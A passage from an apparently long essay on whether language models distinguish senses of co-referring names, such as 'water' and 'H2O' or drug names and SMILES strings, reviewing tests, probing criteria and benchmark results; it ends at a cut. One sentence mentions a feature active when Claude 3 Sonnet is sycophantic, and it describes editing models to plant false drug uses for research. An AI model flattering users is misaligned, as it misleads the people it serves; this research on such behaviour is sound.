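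"Violin" and "fiddle" show how large an effect tone can have when the sense is the same. "Dihydrogen monoxide" seems an ideal partner for "H2O", except that a long-running joke presents it as a deadly chemical found in every river, so a model may connect the name with hoaxes and mock warnings. "Oxidane" avoids the joke but is much rarer. Since every control pair has some flaw, there is reason to use many.

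"Eau" has a drawback too, since it normally occurs in French sentences, and a model may answer differently in French for reasons that have nothing to do with water. Fortunately "H2O" is spelled the same way in both languages. An investigator can therefore ask the same question four times and compare the gaps. If $c$ is the model's credence, or degree of confidence, in a claim that uses the term in question, a sense-tracking model should satisfy

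$$(c_{\text{water}} - c_{\text{H2O}})_{\text{English}} \approx (c_{\text{eau}} - c_{\text{H2O}})_{\text{French}} .$$

If French makes the model more cautious about everything by about the same amount, that amount drops out of the difference. An effect of the string "water" alone would show up only on the left.

A failure would be harder to interpret. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a method for locating and changing a stored fact in a model. Researchers used it to make an older model, GPT-J, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method handles "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately, and Chalmers concludes that it isn't revealing a robust representation of the concept. That seems right, but the reason could be either that the method picks up on strings or that the model had no single concept to find.

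### The two-scenario test

The control pairs show whether a difference follows wording, but not whether it fits the pattern that two-dimensional semantics predicts. To test that, the investigator can turn the two tables for Earth and Twin Earth into questions.

The investigator first gives the model a scenario to take as actual: "Suppose it turns out that chemists have always been mistaken. The clear liquid that fills our lakes and comes out of our taps is XYZ, a compound with no hydrogen in it, and always has been." The investigator then asks, in separate conversations, how likely it is that water is XYZ and how likely it is that H2O is XYZ.

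The next prompt describes the same world as counterfactual: "The liquid in our lakes does contain hydrogen, as chemists believe. But suppose that things had gone differently, and XYZ had filled the lakes instead." The questions are now how likely it is that water would have been XYZ, and how likely it is that H2O would have been XYZ.

Both passages must omit the word "water", as Chalmers's descriptions of scenarios do. It is also better to leave out "H2O" and mention only that XYZ has no hydrogen. If the prompt placed H2O in a flask and XYZ in the lakes, the model could distinguish them just by matching strings.

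An investigator can measure a model's credence by asking it for a number or by comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. These measures may disagree, so it is worth using both and averaging over several phrasings. The credences in the next table are all invented to show what different kinds of model might do.

| Invented model | Actual: water is XYZ | Actual: H2O is XYZ | Counterfactual: water is XYZ | Counterfactual: H2O is XYZ |
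|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tracks both intensions as Chalmers describes them | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B: like A, but torn about counterfactual cases | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| C: uses "H2O" as a nickname for water | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D: reacts only to wording | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Model D is somewhat readier to agree with sentences about "water" than with sentences about "H2O", whatever the scenario. One way to separate it from model A is to subtract the counterfactual gap between the terms from the actual gap:

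$$G = (c_{\text{water}} - c_{\text{H2O}})_{\text{actual}} - (c_{\text{water}} - c_{\text{H2O}})_{\text{counterfactual}} .$$

For model A, $G = 0.93 - 0.08 = 0.85$. For model D, $G = 0.15 - 0.15 = 0$. The subtraction cancels a constant preference for one string, however strong.

But $G$ should not be the only measure. Model B scores only $0.93 - 0.53 = 0.40$ because its answers show the same ambivalence that Tobia and colleagues found in people. Yet its verdicts about the scenario taken as actual match model A's, and those are the verdicts that bear on epistemic intensions.

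Senses can vary between speakers. People who say "pass the H2O" at dinner use the formula as a playful name for whatever is in the jug. For someone who used "H2O" only in this way, it would have the same epistemic intension as "water". If Model C used "H2O" this way, its small gap would be the right result and wouldn't suggest that it had failed to grasp the scenario.

Real wording effects needn't be constant, since a string could matter more in an indicative sentence than in a conditional one. The control terms should therefore go through the same test. "Eau" should produce credences like those for "water", and "dihydrogen monoxide" credences like those for "H2O". More scenarios would also help, because an epistemic intension is a pattern of verdicts across scenarios and Twin Earth supplies only one verdict. For example, if the lakes turn out to contain H2O, model A should go back to rejecting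 "water is XYZ".

### What the model already knows

A model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on many discussions of Twin Earth. If it recognises the story, it may repeat Putnam's verdict that XYZ is not water, even when the prompt asks it to suppose that our own lakes contain XYZ. It would then give "water is XYZ" a low credence in both scenarios and fail the test, even if it had two distinct senses. A model could also pass the test by reproducing model A's answers from discussions of Chalmers in its training data, without using "water" and "H2O" that way anywhere else.

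The model has also learned from a great deal of evidence that water is H2O, so it may answer that XYZ can't be water instead of reasoning within the scenario. Comprehension questions, such as whether the liquid in the taps contains hydrogen, can help catch this. About a third of the people in Tobia and colleagues' first experiment failed their comprehension questions, so we shouldn't assume that models understand the scenario either.

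A less famous scenario would make a recited answer less likely. For example, suppose Dalton's formula was right, and the liquid in our lakes has one hydrogen atom for every oxygen atom. Then water is HO, and "H2O" refers to some other compound, if there is any. Everyday questions are also less likely to prompt a summary of what philosophers think. The investigator could describe someone filling a glass from the tap in this scenario and ask whether there is water in the glass, and then whether there is H2O in it, rather than asking what water is.

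Invented kind terms make a stronger test, because no training text contains them. A prompt might explain that the people of an island seal their boats with an amber resin they call "brell", and that chemists in a distant city have made a compound of carbon and sulphur and named it "tovane". Later the chemists analyse the resin and announce that brell is tovane. The investigator then asks the model to suppose that the chemists mixed up their samples, and that the resin on the boats is and always was a different compound, K. In that case brell is K, and tovane isn't. But if brell really is tovane, and the model is asked what would have happened had the island's trees produced K instead, then on Kripke's view brell would not have been K.

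The two words should swap roles in half of the trials, so that "tovane" is the islanders' word and "brell" the chemists'. Neither string then has an advantage in frequency, spelling or tone. If credence is higher for the islanders' word whichever string is used, the difference can't come from the strings. A third word, which a neighbouring village uses for the same resin, could serve the same purpose as "eau".

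Success on this version would show that a model can keep two senses apart when it learns two terms in different ways, but not that it does so for "water" and "H2O", which it learned from millions of scattered sentences. The prompt also nearly defines both terms, so the model may only need to look back a few lines. An investigator could make the test harder by training the model further on text that uses the new terms, then testing it with a prompt that doesn't explain them. Ideally, a model would pass with the invented terms and give matching results with the familiar ones.

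### From answers to internal states

A model's answers alone don't show what inside the model produces them. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of a text. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Here the property would be whether a term presents a substance by its everyday role, as "water" does, or by its composition, as "H2O" does.

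Harding tests for information with a probe. If $h$ stands for the activations, the information they carry about $Z$ is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the information is there. If both ways of presenting a substance are equally common, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with an error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8.

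A probe could tell "water" from "H2O" from a trace of their spelling alone, so it should be tested on names it wasn't trained on. If a probe trained only on that pair groups "eau" with "water" and "dihydrogen monoxide" with "H2O", it has found something that the names in each group share. That could still be tone, so the test should also include "table salt" and "NaCl", or an informal nickname for a compound.

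To test for use, the investigator changes the activations so that they carry less information about $Z$ but the same information about everything else. Let $a$ be the intervention, $g_Z$ a probe for $Z$ and $g_Y$ a probe for some other property $Y$. The two conditions are

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0 .$$

The inequality requires the probe for $Z$ to become less certain, and the other condition requires the predictions of the probe for $Y$ to stay almost the same. Harding wants both conditions to hold for every other property and for every successful probe that resembles the way the rest of the model might read the activations. In practice, an experimenter can train only several probes and test a limited list of properties. For our question, the list has to include spelling, frequency, language and tone, because testing them separates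 sense from surface form.

The model's performance must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives an example from a referee. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention makes the two equally likely, the model was using information about singular and plural. If the model instead produces "was" and "were" in the same 99 to 1 ratio, the intervention has changed something else. In the two-scenario test, model A's credences of 0.95 and 0.02 should move towards each other, but the model should still be able to spell both terms and describe the liquid in the lakes.

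It may be impossible to remove the information about sense without also disturbing tone. Harding suggests comparing this disturbance with the effect of random changes of the same size, and using texts in which sense and tone are not paired in the usual way, such as a casual conversation between chemists. If nothing separates the two, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Nothing in those activations would then make the difference one of sense rather than tone.

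The misrepresentation criterion applies to mistakes. Suppose a hiker writes, "We ran out of H2O by noon", and a model responds with remarks about molecules. Its activation at "H2O" may represent the term as a description of chemical composition, when the hiker was using it as a nickname for water. If correcting only this error in the activation makes the response sensible, the original activation misrepresented the hiker's use of the term. A state that recorded only the spelling would not be in error, because the model read the spelling correctly.

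These experiments test whether a model represents the senses of words in a text, but a thinker can have two senses for one thing without ever thinking about senses. Chalmers draws a similar distinction when discussing a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is being sycophantic, since a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

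To test whether a model has senses of its own, one would apply Harding's criteria to the substance instead of the word. The activations at "water" and at "H2O" should each carry information about the same substance, guide the model's behavior concerning it, and be capable of misrepresenting it, yet feed into different inferences. This test goes beyond Harding's examples, which concern linguistic properties such as whether a word is a noun. It also reopens the dispute over whether anything in a model is about water, which Harding deliberately avoids by defining representation relative to a task.

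Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but he doesn't think the possibility of misrepresentation helps determine what a state represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for belief, and rejects a separate misrepresentation requirement as redundant. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects the requirement, and objects to tying representation to a particular task because this makes claims about what a model represents much less general.

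The objection about tasks has some force for senses. The sense of "water" is supposed to explain what someone infers from the word, what surprises them and how they describe other people's beliefs. A state that affected only a model's answers about Twin Earth would look more like a method for answering philosophy questions than a sense. An investigator who finds a promising state with the two-scenario test should therefore repeat the intervention on a task that mentions no scenarios. For example, the model could be asked whether someone who knows only that a bottle contains water could be surprised to hear that it contains hydrogen.

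## Do models give different answers when only the name changes?

Models often answer a question differently when it uses another name for the same thing. Most experiments that show this test knowledge of the actual world, such as what a drug treats, rather than judgments about hypothetical scenarios. They therefore bear more directly on conceptual roles and mental files than on epistemic intensions. A changed answer may also have nothing to do with sense. The model may have learned a fact but fail to retrieve it when given one of the names, or it may have trouble processing one of the names.

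### One molecule, three names

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, come closest to comparing "water" with "H2O". Their benchmark, ChemIDBench, covers 896 approved drugs and uses three names for each. For aspirin these are:

- the trivial name, "aspirin"
- the IUPAC name, "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid", which chemists construct from the molecule's structure by international rules
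- the SMILES string, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, which writes out the atoms and bonds in a line (it omits most hydrogen atoms, and the two 1s show where a ring closes)

Most people know aspirin as a headache remedy, much as they know water as what comes out of the tap. The other two names describe the molecule's structure, as "H2O" gives water's composition.

Saadi and Wang asked seven models the same questions using each name and told them to answer without explaining. The models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and all are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, in the order trivial name / IUPAC name / SMILES string. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B is a version of Qwen2.5-14B with extra training in chemistry.

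| Model | What does it treat? | How many nitrogen atoms? | Does it contain a benzene ring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8 / 2.2 / 2.1 | 41.6 / 70.3 / 59.6 | 76.7 / 93.2 / 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 / 5.4 / 1.2 | 33.3 / 59.2 / 65.6 | 58.6 / 80.9 / 86.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5 / 9.5 / 0.9 | 40.0 / 51.8 / 61.6 | 71.0 / 88.6 / 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 / 6.0 / 1.2 | 25.7 / 49.9 / 38.4 | 65.5 / 90.5 / 90.4 |

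Which name works better depends on the question. In all seven models, the trivial name worked best by far for questions about a drug's medical use, but the SMILES string beat it by 13 to 28 percentage points on questions about benzene rings.

A theory of sense predicts much of this. Someone who understands the notation can work out from aspirin's SMILES string that the molecule contains a benzene ring, which is a ring of six carbon atoms. Starting from the word "aspirin", they would have to remember some chemistry. Medical use is the other way round, because the string gives no direct indication of what doctors prescribe the drug for. The IUPAC name also behaves as it should. It looks nothing like the SMILES string but displays the same structure, and in these four models its scores for medical use and benzene rings are much closer to those for SMILES than to those for the trivial name. (In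 Qwen2.5-7B, though, the IUPAC name was hardly better than the trivial name for benzene rings.)

A model could produce some of these results without tracking anything like a sense. A benzene ring often appears in SMILES as a run of characters like `c1ccccc1`, and a model could learn to answer "yes" whenever that run appears. The models' answers about molecular formulas suggest that they parse SMILES poorly. A SMILES string completely determines the formula, yet five of the seven models gave the correct formula more often from the trivial name than from the string. Qwen2-72B was correct 16.7 per cent of the time from the trivial name and 2.9 per cent from the string, presumably because it had memorised some formulas and couldn't count the atoms reliably.

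### Do the models know that the names match?

If a model can't identify the drug that a SMILES string stands for, it is like someone who has never learned that water is H2O, so its failure to give the drug's use is unsurprising.

Saadi and Wang therefore looked for molecules that the models could recognise. In one test, a model saw a SMILES string and chose between the right trivial name and a wrong one. It passed if it chose correctly three times, each time against a different wrong name. ChemDFM-v2.0 passed for 576 of the 896 molecules. The test is fairly lenient, since a model that guessed every time would pass for one molecule in eight, or about 112. For the 576 molecules it passed, ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the medical use of 42.7 per cent from the trivial name but only 4.0 per cent from the string.

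A stricter test asked the model to write the trivial name itself. ChemDFM-v2.0 did this for 62 molecules, and could give the medical use of 40.3 per cent of them from the trivial name but only 3.2 per cent (two molecules) from the string. The older, related model ChemDFM-v1.5 named 72 molecules, and its corresponding scores were 19.4 and 8.3 per cent. No other model in this comparison named more than seven, so the best evidence comes from two related models and a small number of molecules.

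Saadi and Wang call this *cross-identifier binding failure*. The model fails to retrieve a fact it has, and a difference in sense doesn't explain why. A chemist also has two senses for water, but once they know that water is H2O, they can use what they know about water when someone mentions H2O. For some molecules, ChemDFM-v2.0 could supply both "this string is aspirin" and "aspirin treats pain", but it didn't combine them when it had to answer at once. A model that can write out its reasoning might avoid this failure by naming the molecule first.

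Adding the trivial name to the SMILES string raised the scores for medical use almost to the level reached with the trivial name alone. This confirms that the models had learned the facts, though they could have answered from the name and ignored the string.

Giving a model names that don't match is more revealing. Saadi and Wang paired the SMILES string of one molecule, A, with the trivial name of another, B, as if someone wrote out aspirin's structure and called it "caffeine". ChemDFM-v2.0 identified the molecule as B in 85.5 per cent of cases, and it gave B's medical use almost as often as when it saw B's name alone. But 95.3 per cent of its answers about benzene rings were correct for A. If the model had been using a single body of information about one molecule, the mismatch should have interfered with its answers. It seems instead to have used whichever name was more helpful for each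 question. A person who could read only parts of the notation might do the same, and trust the label for everything else.

The models were also poor at spotting a mismatch when asked directly. Counting rejected mismatches is not enough here, because a model that rejects everything would score perfectly. Saadi and Wang used a standard measure of discrimination,

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F),$$

where $H$ is the proportion of wrong names that the model rejects, $F$ is the proportion of right names that it also rejects, and $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a model can't tell right names from wrong ones, $H = F$ and $d' = 0$. When the wrong name belonged to a molecule with a similar structure, ChemDFM-v1.5 rejected 43.1 per cent of wrong names but also 34.5 per cent of right ones, so $d'$ was only 0.22. ChemDFM-v2.0 rejected fewer wrong names, 36.9 per cent, but it wrongly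 rejected only 6.4 per cent of right ones, and its $d'$ was 1.19.

### Teaching a fact under one name

Saadi and Wang also came close to running the teaching test for mental files. They edited the parameters of four models to make them give a false medical use for a drug. They made each edit using the drug's trivial name, then asked about the drug using its SMILES string. One of their two editing methods was ROME, the technique that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

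Such changes tend to spill over, so that the model starts giving the new answer for unrelated drugs too. After subtracting this spillover, Saadi and Wang found no reliable transfer to the SMILES string in six of the eight combinations of model and method. For example, after editing with ROME, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false use 47.9 per cent of the time for the trivial name, 4.0 per cent for the SMILES string and 7.4 per cent for the names of unrelated drugs. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B with ROME, where the figures were 44.2, 21.1 and 8.1 per cent.

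This mostly fits a file account, but a model that had only linked one string of characters to an answer would behave the same way. Repeating the test with a second trivial name for each drug would help distinguish these explanations. If a change made through "paracetamol" carried over to "acetaminophen" but not to the SMILES string, the model would be grouping names by something more than spelling.

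Saadi and Wang also connected the names by training the models further. They trained each model to predict the next word from a SMILES string alone as it had previously done from the string and the trivial name together. They didn't train it on answers to the test questions. After this training, ChemDFM-v2.0 retrieved 0.87 facts per molecule from the string, up from 0.05. This is a little like telling someone that Hesperus is Phosphorus. However, the method needs separate training for each molecule, so it doesn't give the model a general ability to match names.

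### Separating sense from difficulty with the notation

To test whether the problem was limited to chemical notation, Saadi and Wang repeated the experiment with proteins. They compared gene symbols with the codes that a large database uses for proteins, such as P04637. These codes contain no structural information for a model to misread. Models still did far worse with the codes, but they seem not to have known what the codes stood for. None of the five models could give the gene symbol for any code, and they correctly identified where in the cell the protein is found at most 23.9 per cent of the time, less often than if they had always given the most common location. The results for drugs are more informative because the models could get some information from both names.

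Models' answers can also change when only the notation varies and the information it shows stays roughly the same. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine notations that all show a molecule's structure, and performance varied widely between notations. When GPT-5.4-Mini counted the places where a molecule can form a certain kind of hydrogen bond, it was right 81 per cent of the time with SMILES and 98 per cent with CML, a format that lists every atom and bond separately. Someone who understood both formats could translate between them by reasoning alone, so the two descriptions have the same or nearly the same epistemic intension. The gap must therefore come mostly from how hard each format is to read.

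Familiarity doesn't explain the gap either. A format called MolJSON came second overall, although it was introduced in April 2026, after all the models in the study had been released. Raja and colleagues conclude that performance depends on whether a model can parse the structure in the text. This probably also explains some of the differences between SMILES strings and trivial names in ChemIDBench, especially on questions that require counting.

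More capable models do connect common names with structures fairly often. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a small set of single-step questions. The models correctly converted common names into IUPAC names between 44.5 and 78.8 per cent of the time, and into SMILES strings between 29.4 and 56.6 per cent of the time. In the main ChemIDBench test, no model named more than 8 per cent of the drugs from their SMILES strings. The results aren't directly comparable, because ChemIDBench asked for names from structures rather than the reverse, but they suggest that the failures in ChemIDBench partly reflect the age and size of its models.

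### Aliases, initials and misspellings

Chemical names are unusual in how much they reveal about what they name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) studies more ordinary names, mostly of people, places, organisations and works. Its dataset, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. It has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names, each made up of an article's title and another name for the same thing. Only the name in the question changes, so the right answer stays the same.

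For example, Pythia-12B, an openly available model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about "Jack Back", a pseudonym of Guetta's. Sometimes the alternative name gets the better answer. The same model gave baseball as the sport of the footballer José García Castro, but answered correctly when the question called him "Pepillo II".

In a preliminary test on a similar dataset, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7 per cent of 14,489 pairs. Most of these changes were from right to wrong. Pythia-12B answered correctly under the main name in 7,106 pairs, but wrongly under the other name in 2,821 of those (40 per cent).

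Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on RedirectQA, and every model gave some answers that depended on the name. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, made the least difference. Misspellings and other common errors made more, and aliases and abbreviations generally made the most. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones of the same family.

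If models track senses, their answers should change least between spelling variants such as "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", which have the same sense. Pseudonyms can differ in sense, because someone can know about David Guetta and Jack Back without realising that they are the same man. Initials don't fit this explanation so well. Readers who understand "NYT" generally treat it as short for "The New York Times", and the two have the same sense or nearly so, but initials were among the hardest names for the models. Long forms of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they often contain the shorter form. The results seem to follow how much of the familiar wording is kept at least as closely as they follow sense.

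### Are a thing's names linked?

If a model doesn't link two names for the same thing, the simplest possibility is that it stores facts separately under each name. Nishida and colleagues tested this by counting how often names occurred in the training text of ten models for which that text is public. If a model stored facts about Pelé separately under "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", its ability to answer questions that use the longer name should depend only on how often that name occurred, not on how often "Pelé" did.

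Things that people mention often tend to have several common names, so the two frequencies rise together. To separate them, Nishida and colleagues computed partial correlations. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy, $S$ the logarithm of the frequency of the name in the question, and $E$ the logarithm of the total frequency of all names for the thing. The correlation between total frequency and accuracy, with the frequency of the particular name held fixed, is

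$$\rho(E, A \mid S) = \frac{\rho_{EA} - \rho_{ES}\,\rho_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{ES}^2)(1 - \rho_{SA}^2)}} .$$

If models stored facts separately for each name, the partial correlation for the total frequency of all the names should be close to zero. For alternative names in Pythia-12B, it was 0.146, compared with 0.064 for the frequency of the particular name. For main names, it was 0.148, and the name's own frequency had almost no partial correlation. Total frequency kept a positive effect in all ten models, which suggests that what a model learns under one name is partly available under the others.

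The correlations are small, however. A value of 0.146 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation that remains after allowing for the particular name. Fame could also help in other ways, since the answers to questions about famous people may be easier to guess. The balance also differs between models. For alternative names, the frequency of the particular name mattered more than total frequency in OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the ten models.

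Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belong together, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For every correct pair they included two incorrect ones, one with a random character changed and one with the name of a similar but different thing. The model accepted 33.4 per cent of the correct pairs and rejected 71.1 per cent of the incorrect ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of these figures, was 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

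So Pythia-12B could barely recognise that two names share a referent, at least when asked in this way. It is an old model with no training in answering yes-or-no questions. Some of the incorrect pairs are also debatable, because a name with one wrong letter may still refer to the same thing. RedirectQA counts common misspellings as alternative names. But if the model really lacks the information that Jack Back is David Guetta, its different answers about them don't show that something has gone wrong, since we would expect the same from a person who lacked it. The answers would show that the model has two senses only if it also had a grasp of "Jack Back" in its own right, and a wrong guess about his occupation is poor evidence of that.

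### Two names for one drug

Many drugs have more than one ordinary name, so researchers can change the name without introducing a structural notation. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained to predict whether two drugs interact. They replaced both names in each of 556 drug pairs with synonyms, excluding synonyms that looked much like the original names.

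When the prompt contained only the names, the model gave the same answer under both sets of names 73.0 per cent of the time. Two unrelated sets of evenly balanced yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so the model carried some information over from one name to the other, but not much. When the prompt also listed biological facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it, agreement rose to 84.6 per cent.

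Liang and colleagues take the higher figure to show that a model given these facts isn't relying on memorised names. That seems right, but it is little evidence of whether the model links the names. The facts in the prompt stayed the same when the names changed, so the model could base its answer on them even if it had never seen the synonyms. The 73 per cent is more relevant, but interpreting it requires knowing which synonyms the model recognises, which the test didn't measure. The model could change its answer just because it didn't recognise a rare synonym.

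### How much can wording alone change?

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, made an early attempt to test a language model using Frege's distinction. They asked GPT-3.5 a question, had it paraphrase or translate the question, and compared its answers to the two versions. Because the model had written the second version itself, it should have treated both as having the same meaning. They call the versions different "senses" but admit using the word loosely. A faithful translation changes the wording but is supposed to keep the sense, so their study is best read as a measure of surface-form effects.

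When GPT-3.5 was asked twice in the same words who had won various Olympic downhill medals, its answers were consistent 88.9 per cent of the time. The rest differed because the model chooses its words partly at random. When the second question was an English paraphrase, consistency fell to 61.5 per cent. When its answers disagreed, the model had nearly always named two different athletes, usually swapping in someone who had won another medal in the same event or had won a different competition. Ohmer and colleagues found that the quality of the translations and paraphrases could explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

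GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and RedirectQA tests newer ones in a different way. Still, if a paraphrase can change this many answers, a study of co-referring names needs to compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of harmless changes in wording. RedirectQA partly does this, since its spelling variants serve as a control.

Ohmer and colleagues also point out that consistent mistakes are more informative than consistent right answers, because a model may learn the right answer separately in English and German but is less likely to pick up the same mistake in both. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when its English answer was wrong, so some of its consistency probably came from learning the same fact twice. Similarly, if a model gave the same unusual wrong birthplace for "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", that would be good evidence that the names share a store of information.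 RedirectQA can't provide this evidence because its scoring counts any two wrong answers as consistent.

### The reversal curse

Whether a model recognizes that two names refer to the same thing may depend on the order in which it learned them. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) recounts that Berglund's team trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models couldn't answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

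This seems to be another failure to retrieve a fact, rather than a sign that the model has two unconnected senses for the name and the description, which refer to the same person. A person with two senses who accepts that A is B can use this in either direction. The model has learned to continue one phrase with the other, and that training doesn't require it to do the reverse. The reversal curse also affects relations other than identity. For example, a model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but be unable to say who her son is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" isn't always a valid way to reverse "A is B", so a fair test has to use the correct inverse, such as "son" for "mother".

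The reversal curse persists, but it isn't inevitable. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists it as a fundamental failure and describes remedies that reverse or rearrange the training text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the training data of a billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50 per cent.

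Because of the reversal curse, a model that can write aspirin's SMILES string may be unable to name aspirin when given the string. The newer models that Hu and colleagues tested could therefore still have trouble with ChemIDBench. "Water" and "H2O" are less likely to cause this problem, since the training text must connect them in both orders many times. An investigator can check this by asking a model for the formula of water and, in a separate conversation, which substance has the formula H2O.

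## Do two names for one thing lead to one internal representation or two?

A model that answers questions about a thing correctly under either of its two names may have connected the names internally or learned the answers separately for each. To tell which, researchers compare the activations that the names produce, and then change those activations. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for "water" and "H2O" in a single model. But studies of people, places, everyday objects and translated words show where in a model the representations of two names can converge, and what differences remain.

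### From tokens to a chosen word

Work on multilingual models suggests that they process text in three stages, which Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Meanings Meet*. The model turns the words of the input language into something like concepts, works with those, and then turns the result into words of the output language. If two names in one language go through similar stages, the representations of "water" and "H2O" should start out different, converge, and then separate again.

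1. At the input, "water" is usually one vector and "H2O" perhaps three.
2. In the early layers, attention combines the parts of "H2O" at its last token.
3. The model then adds stored facts, such as that the substance falls as rain or contains hydrogen. If both names give access to the same facts, their activations should become more alike.
4. In the last layers, the model prepares its next token. If that token begins one of the names, the activations have to favour one name over the other.

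Even a model with a single concept of water must keep track of which name a text used, or it couldn't quote a sentence about H2O accurately. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) copy single tokens, while others copy whole words by their meaning. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. If a model with those heads disabled turned "a glass of H2O" into "a glass of water", the heads that copy by meaning would seem to carry what the two names have in common and lose some of what distinguishes them.

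### A neuron for Barack Obama

The most detailed evidence of early merging is in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* by Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026). They looked for *entity cells*, single neurons in a model's MLPs that each respond to one person, place or thing. The idea comes from an old neuroscience hypothesis that a person might have one brain cell for their grandmother.

To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each neuron's activation $a$ using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 unrelated prompts, and then scored the neuron:

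$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron gets a high score if it responds strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about. The highest-scoring neuron is the candidate cell. Yona and colleagues identified candidate cells for 200 well-known entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the candidate was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of the entities.

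A neuron can respond reliably to a name without helping the model recall facts about the entity, so the researchers multiplied each candidate neuron's activation by a negative number and checked what the model could still recall. At the strongest setting, suppressing Barack Obama's neuron lowered the score for recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidates, suppression damaged recall of the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model generally.

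Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a cell is enough to retrieve facts. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at "X" to an average over many entities, and then switched on one cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. By this standard, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly when given the real name. On those 109, switching on the right cell gave a correct answer 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for the average alone and 1.8 per cent for another entity's cell. They chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, which probably makes 63.3 per cent somewhat optimistic but can hardly explain a gap this large.

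### The same cell under other names

Yona and colleagues then repeated the search with other forms of a few names. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. They conclude that the cells give access to an entity's identity rather than to a particular string.

The results for the FBI and Paris rule out a neuron that responds to only one spelling. But the variants of each name have the same sense, or nearly so, and a model that separated senses perfectly could still use one neuron for "Paris" in every script. "Mark Twain" is on the list of 200, though the neuron for that name failed the suppression check. Running the search on "Samuel Clemens" would have been a harder test, because the two names can differ in sense. The method would also work for a substance, with prompts such as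 "The density of water" and "The density of H2O".

Another reason for caution is that some cells seem to respond to the last word of a name at least as much as to the thing it names. In the full list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B, the city of Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. In both pairs, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the search reads the activation at the end of the name.

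The results carried over almost unchanged to a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training as an assistant, where the search found the same cell for 190 of the 200 entities. They were weaker in Qwen3-8B, and weaker still in models from other developers:

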